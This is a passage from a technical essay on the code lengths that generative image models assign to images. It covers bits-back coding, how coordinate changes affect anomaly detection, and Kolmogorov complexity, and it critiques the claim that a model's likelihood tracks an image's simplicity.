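Uniform noise is simple, but it rarely gives the tightest bound. *Flow++* tightens the bound by training a second model to choose the noise for each image. Diffusion models are trained on images with Gaussian noise but evaluated with uniform noise, and *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) notes that this mismatch worsens the reported likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes the same mismatch.

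A model can also assign probabilities directly to the integers, without using a density. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) gets 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 this way. The code length depends heavily on the choice of distribution. In the same experiments, a Laplace distribution did well on CIFAR-10, at 3.09 bits per dimension, but needed 24.47 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That is about three times the uncompressed size.

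### Getting bits back from latent variables

Some models don't give an exact value even for Q(x). A *latent-variable model* first draws a hidden variable z and then draws the data given z, so

Q(x) = Σ Q(z) × Q(x | z),

where the sum runs over every possible z. For a neural network there are far too many to add up. A *variational autoencoder*, the type of model that CR-NVAE belongs to, therefore has a second network that guesses which values of z could have produced x. Call its guess G(z | x).

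A sender who picks one plausible z, transmits it, and then transmits x using Q(x | z) wastes bits. Suppose z has two equally likely values and each gives x a probability of 1/4. Then Q(x) is also 1/4 and the ideal code length is 2 bits, but sending z first takes 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The extra bit records which z the sender picked, though the receiver only needs x.

*Bits-back coding* uses that choice to carry other data. The sender starts with some bits that the receiver also needs, such as the compressed form of an earlier image.

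1. The sender decodes some of those bits as if they encoded a value drawn from G(z | x). This produces a z and removes −log₂ G(z | x) bits from the message.
2. The sender encodes x using Q(x | z).
3. The sender encodes z using Q(z).
4. The receiver decodes z, then x, and encodes z with G(z | x), which restores the bits removed in step 1.

In the example, the sender chooses between the two values of z using one bit of other data that is waiting to be sent. The message still grows by 3 bits, but those 3 bits also convey the waiting bit, so x takes 2 bits net.

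Since Q(z) × Q(x | z) equals Q(x) × Q(z | x), the average net length comes to

−log₂ Q(x) + D(G(z | x) ‖ Q(z | x)).

The divergence is the extra code length caused by an imperfect guess. If G always picked the first value of z in the example, no bits would be recovered and x would take 3 bits. The whole expression is the negative of the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which variational autoencoders maximise in training. The negative ELBO is both an upper bound on the ideal code length and the length that an actual code achieves.

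*Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) implements the idea with asymmetric numeral systems. These suit the method because they decode the last symbol first, so each compressed image can supply the spare bits for the next one. On MNIST, the negative ELBO was 1.39 bits per dimension and the compressed files took 1.41, compared with 2.79 for PNG. The precision of the continuous latent variables z made almost no difference to the net length, because finer bins add as many bits in step 3 as they remove in step 1.

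The first image has no predecessor to supply its starting bits. Townsend and colleagues needed about 400 bits to start, which is negligible when spread over 10,000 test images but adds 0.51 bits per dimension when compressing only one. *Proteus* (2026), which describes a system for compressing laser scans, likewise notes that bits-back coding suits whole datasets better than single items unless the starting bits come from another source.

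Dequantization is a case of the same method, with the noise as the latent variable. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) interprets the noisy value as a real-world continuous quantity that a measuring device rounded to an integer. In *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding*, Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019) turned this into a working compressor for normalizing flows. The sender uses spare bits to pick the noise and encodes the noisy image very precisely. The receiver rounds the result and recovers the spare bits. On CIFAR-10, the theoretical length was 3.116 bits per dimension and the compressor achieved 3.118. However, for 32 × 32 ImageNet images, the method had to borrow about 40 spare bits per dimension, five times the raw size of the image.

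According to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), the negative ELBO is a lossless code length for diffusion models too. Researchers can therefore use it without compressing anything, as Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2022) do in *Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model*. But the divergence varies between images. If image A has a lower negative ELBO than image B, Q may still give B the higher probability, because the model's approximation of A's latent variables may be more accurate. This is a particular risk with a foreign data set R, since G was not trained on it. In *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) shrink the gap between the negative ELBO and the negative log-probability by using many samples of the latent variables at once. They report improved compression, especially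 for out-of-distribution and sequential data.

### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling pixels shifts every image's log-density by the same amount, so the images' ranking by density stays the same, but other changes of coordinates can alter it.

Let z = f(x), where f is smooth and reversible. A tiny interval of width w around x becomes an interval of width |f′(x)| × w around z. It contains the same probability as before, so

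q_X(x) × w = q_Z(z) × |f′(x)| × w.

In several dimensions, the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives, |det J(x)|, replaces |f′(x)|. It is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x. Cancelling w and taking logarithms gives

log₂ q_X(x) = log₂ q_Z(f(x)) + log₂ |det J(x)|.

A normalizing flow computes its log-likelihood from this formula. Its designers build f from steps whose determinants are easy to compute, and the log-determinants of the steps add up. (A later section looks at which of the two terms drives a flow's rankings.)

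Now let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is 1 throughout the interval, so all points rank equally. But the density of X² at y is 1/(2√y), which decreases with y, and the density of √X at v is 2v, which increases with v.

| Coordinate | Density at the point x = 0.1 | Density at the point x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 5 | 0.56 |
| √x | 0.63 | 1.90 |

All three rows describe the same random number, and their code lengths don't conflict once we state the bins. If the sender rounds x to the nearest 0.001, both points take 9.97 bits whichever coordinate we use for the density, because the bin widths change with the coordinate. If the sender rounds x² to the nearest 0.001 instead, the first point takes 7.64 bits and the second 10.81. Rounding x² produces a different message, which specifies small values of x less precisely than large ones.

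Ordinary changes of coordinates can greatly change the density a model assigns to an image. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated how a model's density changes when the colours of a picture are written as hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. For 20 images from CIFAR-10, the log-density changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, so the shift differs by up to 1.58 bits from one image to another. That is more than the average gap of 1.07 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues had found between CIFAR-10 and a collection of house-number photographs under the same model. The choice of colour system can therefore reverse which of two images has the higher density.

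### Can a perfect density define an anomaly?

Many anomaly detection methods flag the points with the lowest density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that these methods can fail even when the model fits perfectly. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on which reversible description of it we use. For example, a photograph of a broken machine part still shows a broken part after a reversible change of colour system.

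Density violates this principle because a change of coordinates can alter it almost arbitrarily. Any continuous distribution with positive density on a convex region has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform, giving every point the same density. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that one can choose almost any positive score s(x) and find coordinates in which the density at each point equals that score. The construction stretches a single coordinate locally by a factor of q(x)/s(x), which divides the original density q(x) by that factor and leaves s(x).

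Requiring a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, would not prevent this in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh show that a carefully placed twist of the coordinates can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

A milder change of coordinates, not chosen to defeat the detector, can also ruin it. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, on data resembling a search for new particles, with a bell-shaped background and a signal shifted to one side. A normalizing flow found the signal reasonably well in the original coordinates, failed after a transformation that made the background uniform, and systematically discarded the signal after another. A classifier that compared a mixed sample with pure background performed equally well every time, because it estimates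 a ratio of two densities, in which the volume factor cancels.

Density may still work well in particular coordinates, but the choice of coordinates needs a justification that the density itself can't provide. Some fields have a natural candidate. For orbits, *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026) suggests measuring density relative to a volume that the laws of motion preserve, and requires authors to declare whichever volume they use.

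An image file is a list of integers, so the file format already fixes the precision of the data. Relabelling those integers reversibly doesn't change the image's probability. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) relies on this when it recodes colours with an exact integer transformation before scoring, so its bits per dimension are comparable with those of models that work on red, green and blue.

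Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, and that reversible changes of coordinates don't change probabilities. But they point out that the bins have to be chosen. In one of their examples, nearly every pixel is one of 1,000 slightly different, equally common shades of black. White is a single colour, about as common as any one of those shades, and a certain dark grey is ten times rarer.

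| Colour | Probability | Ideal code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 1,000 shades of black | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| White | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| Dark grey | 0.0001 | 13.29 |
| All shades of black in one bin | 0.9989 | 0.0016 |

A person looking at the picture of a few white dots on black would call the dots unusual. On the pixel grid, white is no more surprising than any particular shade of black, and only dark grey is more surprising. Merging the shades of black into one bin gives white a code length of 9.97 bits and black a code length of almost zero.

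The reply therefore works for compression, where the task is to reproduce the file, including its grid. It is a much weaker defence of anomaly detection, because camera makers and dataset builders chose the sensor's response, the colour encoding and the image size for unrelated reasons, and different choices would have grouped the same scenes into different bins.

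## Deciding when a short code means a simple object

Once we have chosen the bins, every image has an ideal code length under a model, and it is tempting to call the images with the shortest codes simple. But "simple" can refer to three different quantities:

| Sense of "simple" | Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Few bits under P's own code | −log₂ P(x) | How often P produces x |
| Small compressed size | Length of x after gzip, PNG or similar | Which patterns the compressor exploits |
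| Short program | Kolmogorov complexity K(x) | x itself, up to a constant set by the choice of machine |

The same object can be simple in one sense and complex in another. The novel in the four-symbol source had a one-bit codeword, though no general compressor would shrink its text to anywhere near one bit. A few lines of code can output the first million binary digits of π, but gzip can hardly shorten them.

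Distributions can also be simple or complex, but a distribution's complexity need not match that of the data it produces. The distribution of a fair coin flip is about as simple as a distribution can be, yet nearly every long string of flips is complex. Conversely, if a machine prints rows of zeros, and the frequency of each row length is an arbitrary number with twenty decimals, the distribution takes a long table to describe, although every row is simple.

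### The length of the shortest program

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit the idea of measuring complexity by program length to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who developed it independently in the 1960s. Kolmogorov wanted a measure that applies to individual objects. He thought Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel.

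To define K(x), we choose a universal machine, a computer that can run any other computer's programs. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output x and stop. The usual definition also requires that no complete program is the beginning of another. The shortest programs then form a prefix code, so their lengths obey the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ 1.

The Python program print("H"*10000) outputs ten thousand heads and is 16 characters, or 128 bits, long. A string without any pattern needs a program that contains the whole string, so its complexity is about equal to its length. Most strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity ten or more bits below its length.

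Changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. For example, any Java program for x can be turned into a LISP program by adding a Java interpreter written in LISP, so the complexity in LISP exceeds the complexity in Java by at most the length of that interpreter. This difference hardly matters for very complex strings, but it can matter a lot for a single simple or short one. One can design a universal machine that outputs a particular photograph when given the one-bit program 0, and treats everything after an initial 1 as an ordinary program. Every other string then needs a program only one bit longer than before.

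K is also uncomputable, so no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. We could put it in a loop that tries strings in order until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. The combined program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, but it would print a string whose shortest program is over a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

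We can still find upper bounds on K(x). *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) notes that any program that reproduces the data provides one. A compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program, so K(x) is at most the compressed size plus a constant. The compressed size can be far larger than K(x), because gzip exploits repetitions and symbol frequencies but misses many other regularities. The billion bits from the stream cipher discussed earlier have a complexity of at most 256 bits plus the length of the cipher program, but no practical compressor would shorten them.

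Limiting how long the programs may run makes the complexity computable, but it does not make the calculation practical. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, the task has no efficient algorithm if secure one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume. (A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.)

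Practical measures also disagree about which strings are simple. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) compared five of them on 200-bit strings. Nearly all random strings are complex, so the researchers used a sampling method that finds strings at every level of complexity. The 1976 Lempel–Ziv method and context tree weighting ranked the strings similarly. But the 1978 Lempel–Ziv method and the block decomposition method each gave low complexity to many strings that the other rated as complex.

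Erturk and colleagues also point out that a compressor, like any code, implies a probability distribution. An image's compressed size is therefore in effect its code length under a second distribution, which the compressor's designers chose. If the model's distribution and the compressor's rank images alike, that agreement needs an explanation.

### An upper and a lower bound on complexity

Two inequalities connect K(x) with the ideal code length. The first holds for every x and every distribution P that a program can compute:

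K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + c.

Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P's probabilities, and c is a constant that depends only on the machine. To prove the inequality, we write a program for x in three parts: the program for P, a routine that builds a prefix code from P's probabilities, and the codeword for x. The first part takes K(P) bits, the routine has a fixed length, and the codeword is less than one bit longer than −log₂ P(x). This is a two-part code, as used in minimum description length.

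Probable objects are therefore simple if P is simple. The bound also holds with a model Q in place of P, but Q may be complex. For example, writing out a network with 10 million parameters at two bytes each takes 160 million bits, about 6,500 times the raw size of a CIFAR-10 image, so the upper bound is useless for a single image. The description counts only once for a whole collection, though, so over a million images it adds an average of 160 bits per image.

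The second inequality is a lower bound, and it applies to data that come from P. For any s > 0, the probability that

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − s

is at most 2^(−s). This is the earlier limit on how often a codeword can beat its ideal length, applied to the code formed by the shortest programs. With s = 20, fewer than one draw in a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than its ideal code length.

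Taken together, the bounds confine the complexity of nearly every draw from a simple P to a narrow range around its ideal code length. They hold on average too. Grünwald and Vitányi and Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) both prove that

H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) × K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c.

So for a simple distribution, entropy is close to average complexity.

Simple objects are not necessarily probable. Rearranging the upper bound gives P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P) + c − K(x)), which limits the probability of complex objects but sets no minimum probability for simple ones. The lower bound doesn't set one either. It allows x to have a program of 100 bits and an ideal code length of 10,000 bits, as long as objects with a gap at least this large have a total probability under P of at most 2^(−9,900). Goldberg and colleagues describe the two theories of information as "related, but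 not interchangeable", and note that a string with a short program need not have a short code under a given source.

### Two coins and a list

Long strings of coin flips make the difference visible, because with 10,000 flips the constants no longer matter much.

| String of 10,000 flips | Bits under the 0.9 coin | Bits under the fair coin | Shortest Python program, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,520 | 10,000 | At most 128 |
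| Heads and tails alternating | 17,370 | 10,000 | At most 128 |
| All tails | 33,219 | 10,000 | At most 128 |
| Binary digits of π | About 17,400 | 10,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Typical string from the 0.9 coin | About 4,690 | 10,000 | About 4,690, plus a decoder |
| Typical string from the fair coin | About 17,400 | 10,000 | About 10,000 |

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. Among strings of a fixed length, all heads and all tails are equally simple, but all heads is the most probable and all tails is the least. Someone who checked only all heads could wrongly conclude that simple data always get short codes. Code length here depends only on the number of tails, whether or not they form a pattern. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, cite a general result for biased coins, that the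 single most probable and single least probable outputs are both the simplest.

For the fair coin, every string has the same code length, while the complexities range from about 100 bits to about 10,000, so the code length doesn't indicate which strings are simple. Both bounds still hold. No string is much more complex than 10,000 bits, and strings far below that are improbable because there are so few of them.

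Suppose someone generates a list of 256 random 64-bit strings, and P is the uniform distribution over them. A receiver who has the list needs only a string's position, so each string can be encoded in 8 bits. A general compressor needs about 64 bits, plus any file format overhead, because it doesn't have the list and the strings contain no pattern. Their Kolmogorov complexity is also about 64 bits. The string of 64 zeros is as simple as a 64-bit string can be, but it is almost certainly not on the list. If it isn't, it has probability zero under P and therefore no finite code length.

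The upper bound allows this because the distribution is complex. Describing the list takes about 14,700 bits, even if we ignore the order of the entries, so K(P) is much larger than the gap between 8 and 64. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same point with a source that has only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are.

### Levin's theorem and the universal prior

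In these cases we knew P. The best general argument that simple objects are probable starts from not knowing it.

Imagine feeding a universal machine with random bits from a fair coin, as if they were a program. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so the probability that the machine outputs x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p that outputs x. The shortest of these programs contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so M(x) can't be smaller than that. In 1974, Leonid Levin proved that it can't be much larger either:

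2^(−K(x)) ≤ M(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

This is *Levin's coding theorem*. The right half is harder to prove, because infinitely many longer programs might output x and together add a lot to M(x). It resembles the upper bound on complexity, with M in place of P. That bound requires a computable distribution, and M isn't computable, but we can approximate M from below by running more programs for longer. Levin showed that this is enough to build a code with lengths close to −log₂ M(x).

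The missing converse is true for M. A simple object must be probable, and each extra bit of complexity roughly halves its probability. Solomonoff proposed using such a distribution, now called the *universal prior*, as a prior when the true distribution is unknown. It is like the mixture codes for an unknown coin, but it covers every computable distribution and gives each P a weight of about 2^(−K(P)). A code built from it is therefore at most about K(P) + c bits longer than the ideal code under P, however long the data are. If P has a 1,000-bit description, the excess is at most about 1,000 bits plus the constant, even on a gigabyte of data. Nobody can run this code, but the theoretical bound on its length requires few assumptions.

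However, the guarantee is only a lower bound. The universal prior never gives x much less probability than a simple P does, but it can give x far more. In the example with the list, it assigns a large weight to 64 zeros, which P never produces. Correcting this would take some data from P.

The prior also favours individual simple objects, not simple objects as a group. A particular string of complexity 20 is about 2^980 times as probable as one of complexity 1,000, but there are vastly more strings of complexity 1,000, so accepting the prior gives no reason to expect most data to be simple.

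### Why the universal prior may not apply

The constant c is fixed, but nobody knows how large it is for a given machine, and no limit holds for all machines. A constant of 30 bits allows probabilities to differ by a factor of a billion. The machine that outputs a photograph in response to one bit gives that photograph a probability of at least 1/2. Alaskandarani and Dingle acknowledge that nobody knows how to remove the dependence on the machine, but consider it a modest problem because many real phenomena are complex enough to make the constant negligible. This is a weak defence of a claim about simple data, because the simplest objects have the smallest K and the constant therefore affects them the most.

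A more serious problem is that the world may not produce data by running random programs. Alaskandarani and Dingle suggest asking whether a natural system is powerful enough to carry out any computation and, if so, whether it runs a random selection of programs. A desktop computer is powerful enough, but if someone uses it only to predict how random RNA molecules fold, the digits of π will not appear especially often among its outputs, even though they are simple. The weather over London might also be capable of arbitrary computation, but a daily temperature record seems to come from a narrow set of physical laws.

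The prior 2^(−K(x)) also represents a state of ignorance. After a model is trained on thousands of photographs, its probabilities should reflect what photographs contain, which may move them far from that prior.

### Simplicity bias in input–output maps

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, reply that something like Levin's theorem holds without a universal machine. They consider maps from inputs to outputs, such as the rules by which an RNA sequence folds into a shape. Picking inputs at random gives each output x a probability P(x). Anyone who has the map can run it on every input, tabulate how often each output occurs, and build a Shannon code from the table. A simple map therefore has a simple P, so the upper bound on complexity applies.

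To get a testable prediction, they replaced K(x) with K̃(x), an estimate based on Lempel–Ziv compression, and allowed for the unknown constants with two adjustable numbers:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a × K̃(x) − b).

The resulting pattern is called *simplicity bias*. It is expected if the map has a short description, is nonlinear, has many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and does not produce pseudorandom results like the digits of π, whose complexity a compressor would overestimate.

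The predicted ceiling fitted well for RNA folding, a model of the body's daily clock, a financial trading model and a system for drawing plants. For RNA molecules of 55 letters, *a* was 0.32, so ten extra bits of estimated complexity lower the ceiling about ninefold. The distributions were very lopsided. In the clock model, half of the inputs produced 2% of the outputs. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) found a roughly exponential ceiling for shapes assembled from cubes.

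One of their experiments shows why the map has to be simple. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each +1 or −1, and recorded only whether each number in the result was negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The matrix contains 1,024 random choices, and these determine which outputs are common. When the researchers built each matrix by shifting a single row, common outputs tended to be simple only if that row was very simple. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) likewise notes that an arbitrarily complex map could remove any connection between probability and complexity.

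These results answer part of the objection to the universal prior, because many natural processes are much more plausibly described as a simple mechanism with random inputs than as a computer running random programs. But the results don't give a lower bound on the probability of simple outputs. A universal machine gives every simple output a substantial probability because it can run the shortest program for that output. An ordinary map may have no input equivalent to that program, so it may give some simple outputs a low probability.

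Alaskandarani and Dingle found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map they examined. In one example, they converted World Bank statistics into 16-bit strings, with a 1 marking each value above the average of its series. A block of 0s followed by a block of 1s has the same estimated complexity as a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, but it is about a thousand times as common. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first string, whereas the second requires one extremely low value among high ones.

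*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) offers a partial explanation. Outputs far below the ceiling tend to come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so an output that depends on them is rare.

Alaskandarani and Dingle also measured how well complexity alone predicts probability. For each pair of outputs, they guessed that the simpler one was more probable. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

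| Map | Correct when random inputs produced the pair | Correct when every output was equally likely to be picked |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer (a very limited computer) | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The last three figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because rare outputs were missing from the samples. The guesses are better in the middle column because random inputs mostly produce outputs near the ceiling. A foreign data set R does not come from the map, so neither column measures how well the rule would work on it.

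Noise weakens the pattern as well. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) found that adding measurement noise to simulated sequences gradually flattened the relation between complexity and probability. Noise also makes the data more complex. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) quote a theorem in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* which implies that flipping each bit of a very simple million-bit string with a probability of 1% almost always raises its complexity to about 80,000 bits or more. A photograph of a blank wall can look simple but have a high K(x) because the file records the sensor's noise.

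*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists neural networks among the systems with simplicity bias. In that research, the inputs are a network's parameters and the output is the function it computes. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), both theory and experiments support the view that random parameters yield simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones. For a density model, this function is Q, not an image. If training favours a simple Q, then K(Q) is small and the images with short codes must be simple. But a simple Q can still give a simple image a very long code, as the 0.9 coin does with a row of tails.

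## Checking the argument that likelihood tracks simplicity

The bounds on complexity don't settle which images a trained model favours. Some researchers have nevertheless argued directly from Shannon's theorem that simple images get high likelihoods. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, wanted to explain why normalizing flows trained on one set of photographs often give higher likelihoods to simpler pictures from elsewhere. Their main explanation concerns how flows arrange images internally, and they offer the theorem as further support. The argument has four steps:

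1. For images from P, the average ideal code length is at most the average length under any lossless compressor: Σ P(x) × (−log₂ P(x)) ≤ Σ P(x) × L(x).
2. The code with the smallest average length gives short codewords to probable images and long ones to improbable images.
3. The complexity of an image is L(x)/d, where L(x) is its size after lossless JPEG2000 compression and d is the number of pixel values.
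4. Therefore "the theorem implies that images with less complexity are assigned higher likelihoods".

Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, use the same link in reverse. Their method, SimpleBits, measures an image's complexity as −log₂ Q(x)/d, where Q is Glow, a normalizing flow trained on 80 million small pictures. A second network rewrites images to lower this number while still letting a classifier learn its task from them. When the researchers put a picture of clothing next to a handwritten digit and trained the classifier to name the digit, the second network erased the clothing.

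If complexity means code length under Q, then "simple images have short codes" is true by definition and can't count as evidence. In their work on SimpleBits, Schirrmeister and colleagues use Shannon's theorem only to convert likelihoods into bits. They call the result complexity based on the observation that image models tend to give simpler-looking pictures fewer bits. They also saved the rewritten images as PNG files and found that the average file size fell with the bits per dimension. That check covers averages over images their own network had simplified, so an arbitrary picture with a short code might still have a large PNG file.

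### The best code for P is not JPEG2000

The first two steps are sound. Shannon's lower bound applies to JPEG2000 as it does to any other lossless format. An optimal code never gives a more probable image a longer codeword than a less probable one, since swapping the two codewords would lower the average length.

The argument first goes wrong in defining complexity, because L(x) changes meaning. In step 2 it is the length of x under the best code for P, but in step 3 it is the length under JPEG2000, a format whose design does not depend on P. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, treat a compressor as a probabilistic model of its own. An image with a small JPEG2000 file is probable under JPEG2000's distribution, but not necessarily under P.

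The two codes can differ greatly in length. On handwritten digits, PNG needed about 1,080 more bits per image than the compressor that Townsend and colleagues built from a model. The entropy of P can't exceed the model's average code length, so PNG's average is at least that far above the ideal. Like PNG, JPEG2000 wasn't designed specifically for digits.

### What holds for images that come from P

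A weaker version of the argument holds for single images. An earlier section showed that a code fixed in advance rarely beats the ideal code for P by many bits. Bloem and de Rooij (2017), in *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression*, call this the no-hypercompression inequality and use it as a statistical test. If another code encodes the data in k fewer bits than the ideal code for P, they reject P with confidence 1 − 2^(−k).

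Now let the other code be JPEG2000. If x comes from P, the chance that −log₂ P(x) exceeds the JPEG2000 length by 20 bits or more is at most one in a million. A small file therefore limits how long the ideal code length is likely to be. For example, if an image from P has an 8,000-bit file, its ideal code length is almost certainly below 8,020 bits.

A large file doesn't set a lower bound on the ideal code length. Another image from P might have a 12,000-bit file and an ideal code length of 5,000 bits, because the code for P can exploit patterns that JPEG2000 misses. The image with the larger file would then be more probable. The upper bound also applies only to probabilities under P and images drawn from P.

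Osada and colleagues use the theorem correctly in an appendix, where they need only its lower bound on average code length. They consider the images that a flow generates from a small region of its *latent space*, the space of simple random vectors that the flow turns into images. The average JPEG2000 length of these images is at least their entropy, so small files imply low entropy. If the images form a bell-shaped cluster, low entropy implies that the cluster is tight.

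From there they argue that simple images have high likelihoods, but their inequality only allows for this and doesn't require it, so the claim depends on experiments. The inequality limits the product of two factors, and the limit is lower for simpler images. One factor is the share of the region's points that lie more than a fixed distance from its centre. The other is small if the flow can stretch space strongly in that region. The product can be small when only one of the factors is, and a flow that can stretch space strongly need not do so at every point.

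### Two good codes with opposite rankings

Even a code that is nearly optimal for P can rank rare images in almost any order. Take the four-symbol source again, but let it occasionally produce a blank picture or a picture of static:

| Outcome | Probability | Length in code A | Length in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.250 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0.125 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 0.122 | 4 | 4 |
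| Blank picture | 0.002 | 5 | 12 |
| Static | 0.001 | 12 | 5 |
| **Average length** | | **1.885** | **1.892** |

The entropy is 1.773 bits, so both codes are within 0.12 bits of it. The best possible prefix code averages 1.878 bits, which is only 0.007 bits better than code A and 0.014 better than code B. Yet the blank picture's codeword is 7 bits shorter than the static's in code A and 7 bits longer in code B. The average lengths alone therefore can't be used to tell which code gives the blank picture the shorter codeword.

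Even in an optimal code, two equally probable outcomes can have codewords of different lengths, and either outcome can have the shorter one. Congero and Zeger (2023), in *Competitive Advantage of Huffman and Shannon-Fano Codes*, give the example of four symbols with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Codeword lengths of 2, 2, 2, 2 and of 1, 2, 3, 3 both average 2 bits, the minimum for a prefix code. Swapping the first two codewords of the second code changes which of the two most probable symbols has the shorter codeword but leaves the average unchanged.

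The table has only six outcomes, while a small colour image can take 256^3,072 values, nearly all of them rare or impossible under P. A claim about how a code treats unusual images is about outcomes whose code lengths the average hardly constrains.

### A model trained on a single image

The theorem's inequality contains the true distribution, P, but the argument's conclusion is about the likelihoods of a trained model, Q. Osada and colleagues distinguish the two when they describe flows, and they note that P is "generally unknown". To draw a conclusion about Q from the inequality, they would need Q to be close to P at the images in question. A small average divergence doesn't guarantee that, as we saw with the model that put half its probability on an impossible symbol.

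In recent experiments, changing the training data had little effect on how models ranked images by density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, trained Glow and two autoregressive image models, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then retrained each model on only the 10% of training images it had given the lowest density, mostly busy, textured ones. The retrained models ordered the test images much as before, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 (where 1 means the same order), and still ranked simple images highest.

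Then they trained the models on a single complex photograph. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++, which seemed to assign higher likelihood to images with colours and textures like those in the photograph.

If P always produces this photograph, its entropy is zero. The ideal code for P encodes the photograph in zero bits and has no codeword for anything else, so Shannon's theorem gives no reason to expect any particular order among the test images. The order that iGPT and Glow produced must come from the networks and how they learn. Part of Glow's order was there before training, since an untrained copy already had a correlation of 0.48 with the fully trained model, compared with 0.03 for iGPT. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's density ranking can be "strongly decoupled" from its training distribution,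 but leave the cause open.

### Premises that would repair the argument

The argument needs some extra premises to work. For an image x, let A(x) be the number of bits by which its compressed size exceeds the ideal code length under P, and let B(x) be the number of bits by which its code length under Q does. Then

−log₂ Q(x) = L(x) − A(x) + B(x).

Two premises are enough:

- Across the images being compared, the compressor's excess A varies by less than s bits.
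- Across the same images, the model's excess B varies by less than t bits.

If the files of two of these images differ in size by at least s + t bits, the image with the smaller file must have the higher likelihood. The excesses can be large as long as they are nearly constant across images. For example, a file header that adds the same number of bits to every image does not change the ranking.

How demanding this is depends on the images. Suppose each excess varies by up to 0.2 bits per dimension (about 614 bits per image) across a set of 32 × 32 colour images. The premises then determine the order of two images only if their files differ by about 1,230 bits or more.

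Nobody can check either premise directly, because both contain the unknown P. For images that P never produces, A and B aren't even finite. But P cancels when we subtract one excess from the other:

B(x) − A(x) = −log₂ Q(x) − L(x).

So a single premise that doesn't involve P would be enough, namely that the gap between the model's code length and the compressed size varies little across the images. Anyone with the model and the compressor can compute both numbers for any image. But this premise is nearly the same as the claim that the model and the compressor rank images alike, which the argument was supposed to prove.

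The link between likelihood and simplicity is therefore an empirical claim about a particular model, compressor and set of images. It may well hold in many cases, because image compressors and image models both exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels and so can encode a smooth picture in few bits. The link is also more plausible for a model trained on a broad collection, like the one in SimpleBits, than for one trained only on chest X-rays. Serrà and colleagues measure the link as a correlation, and the next section covers their results.

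### The average code length of foreign data

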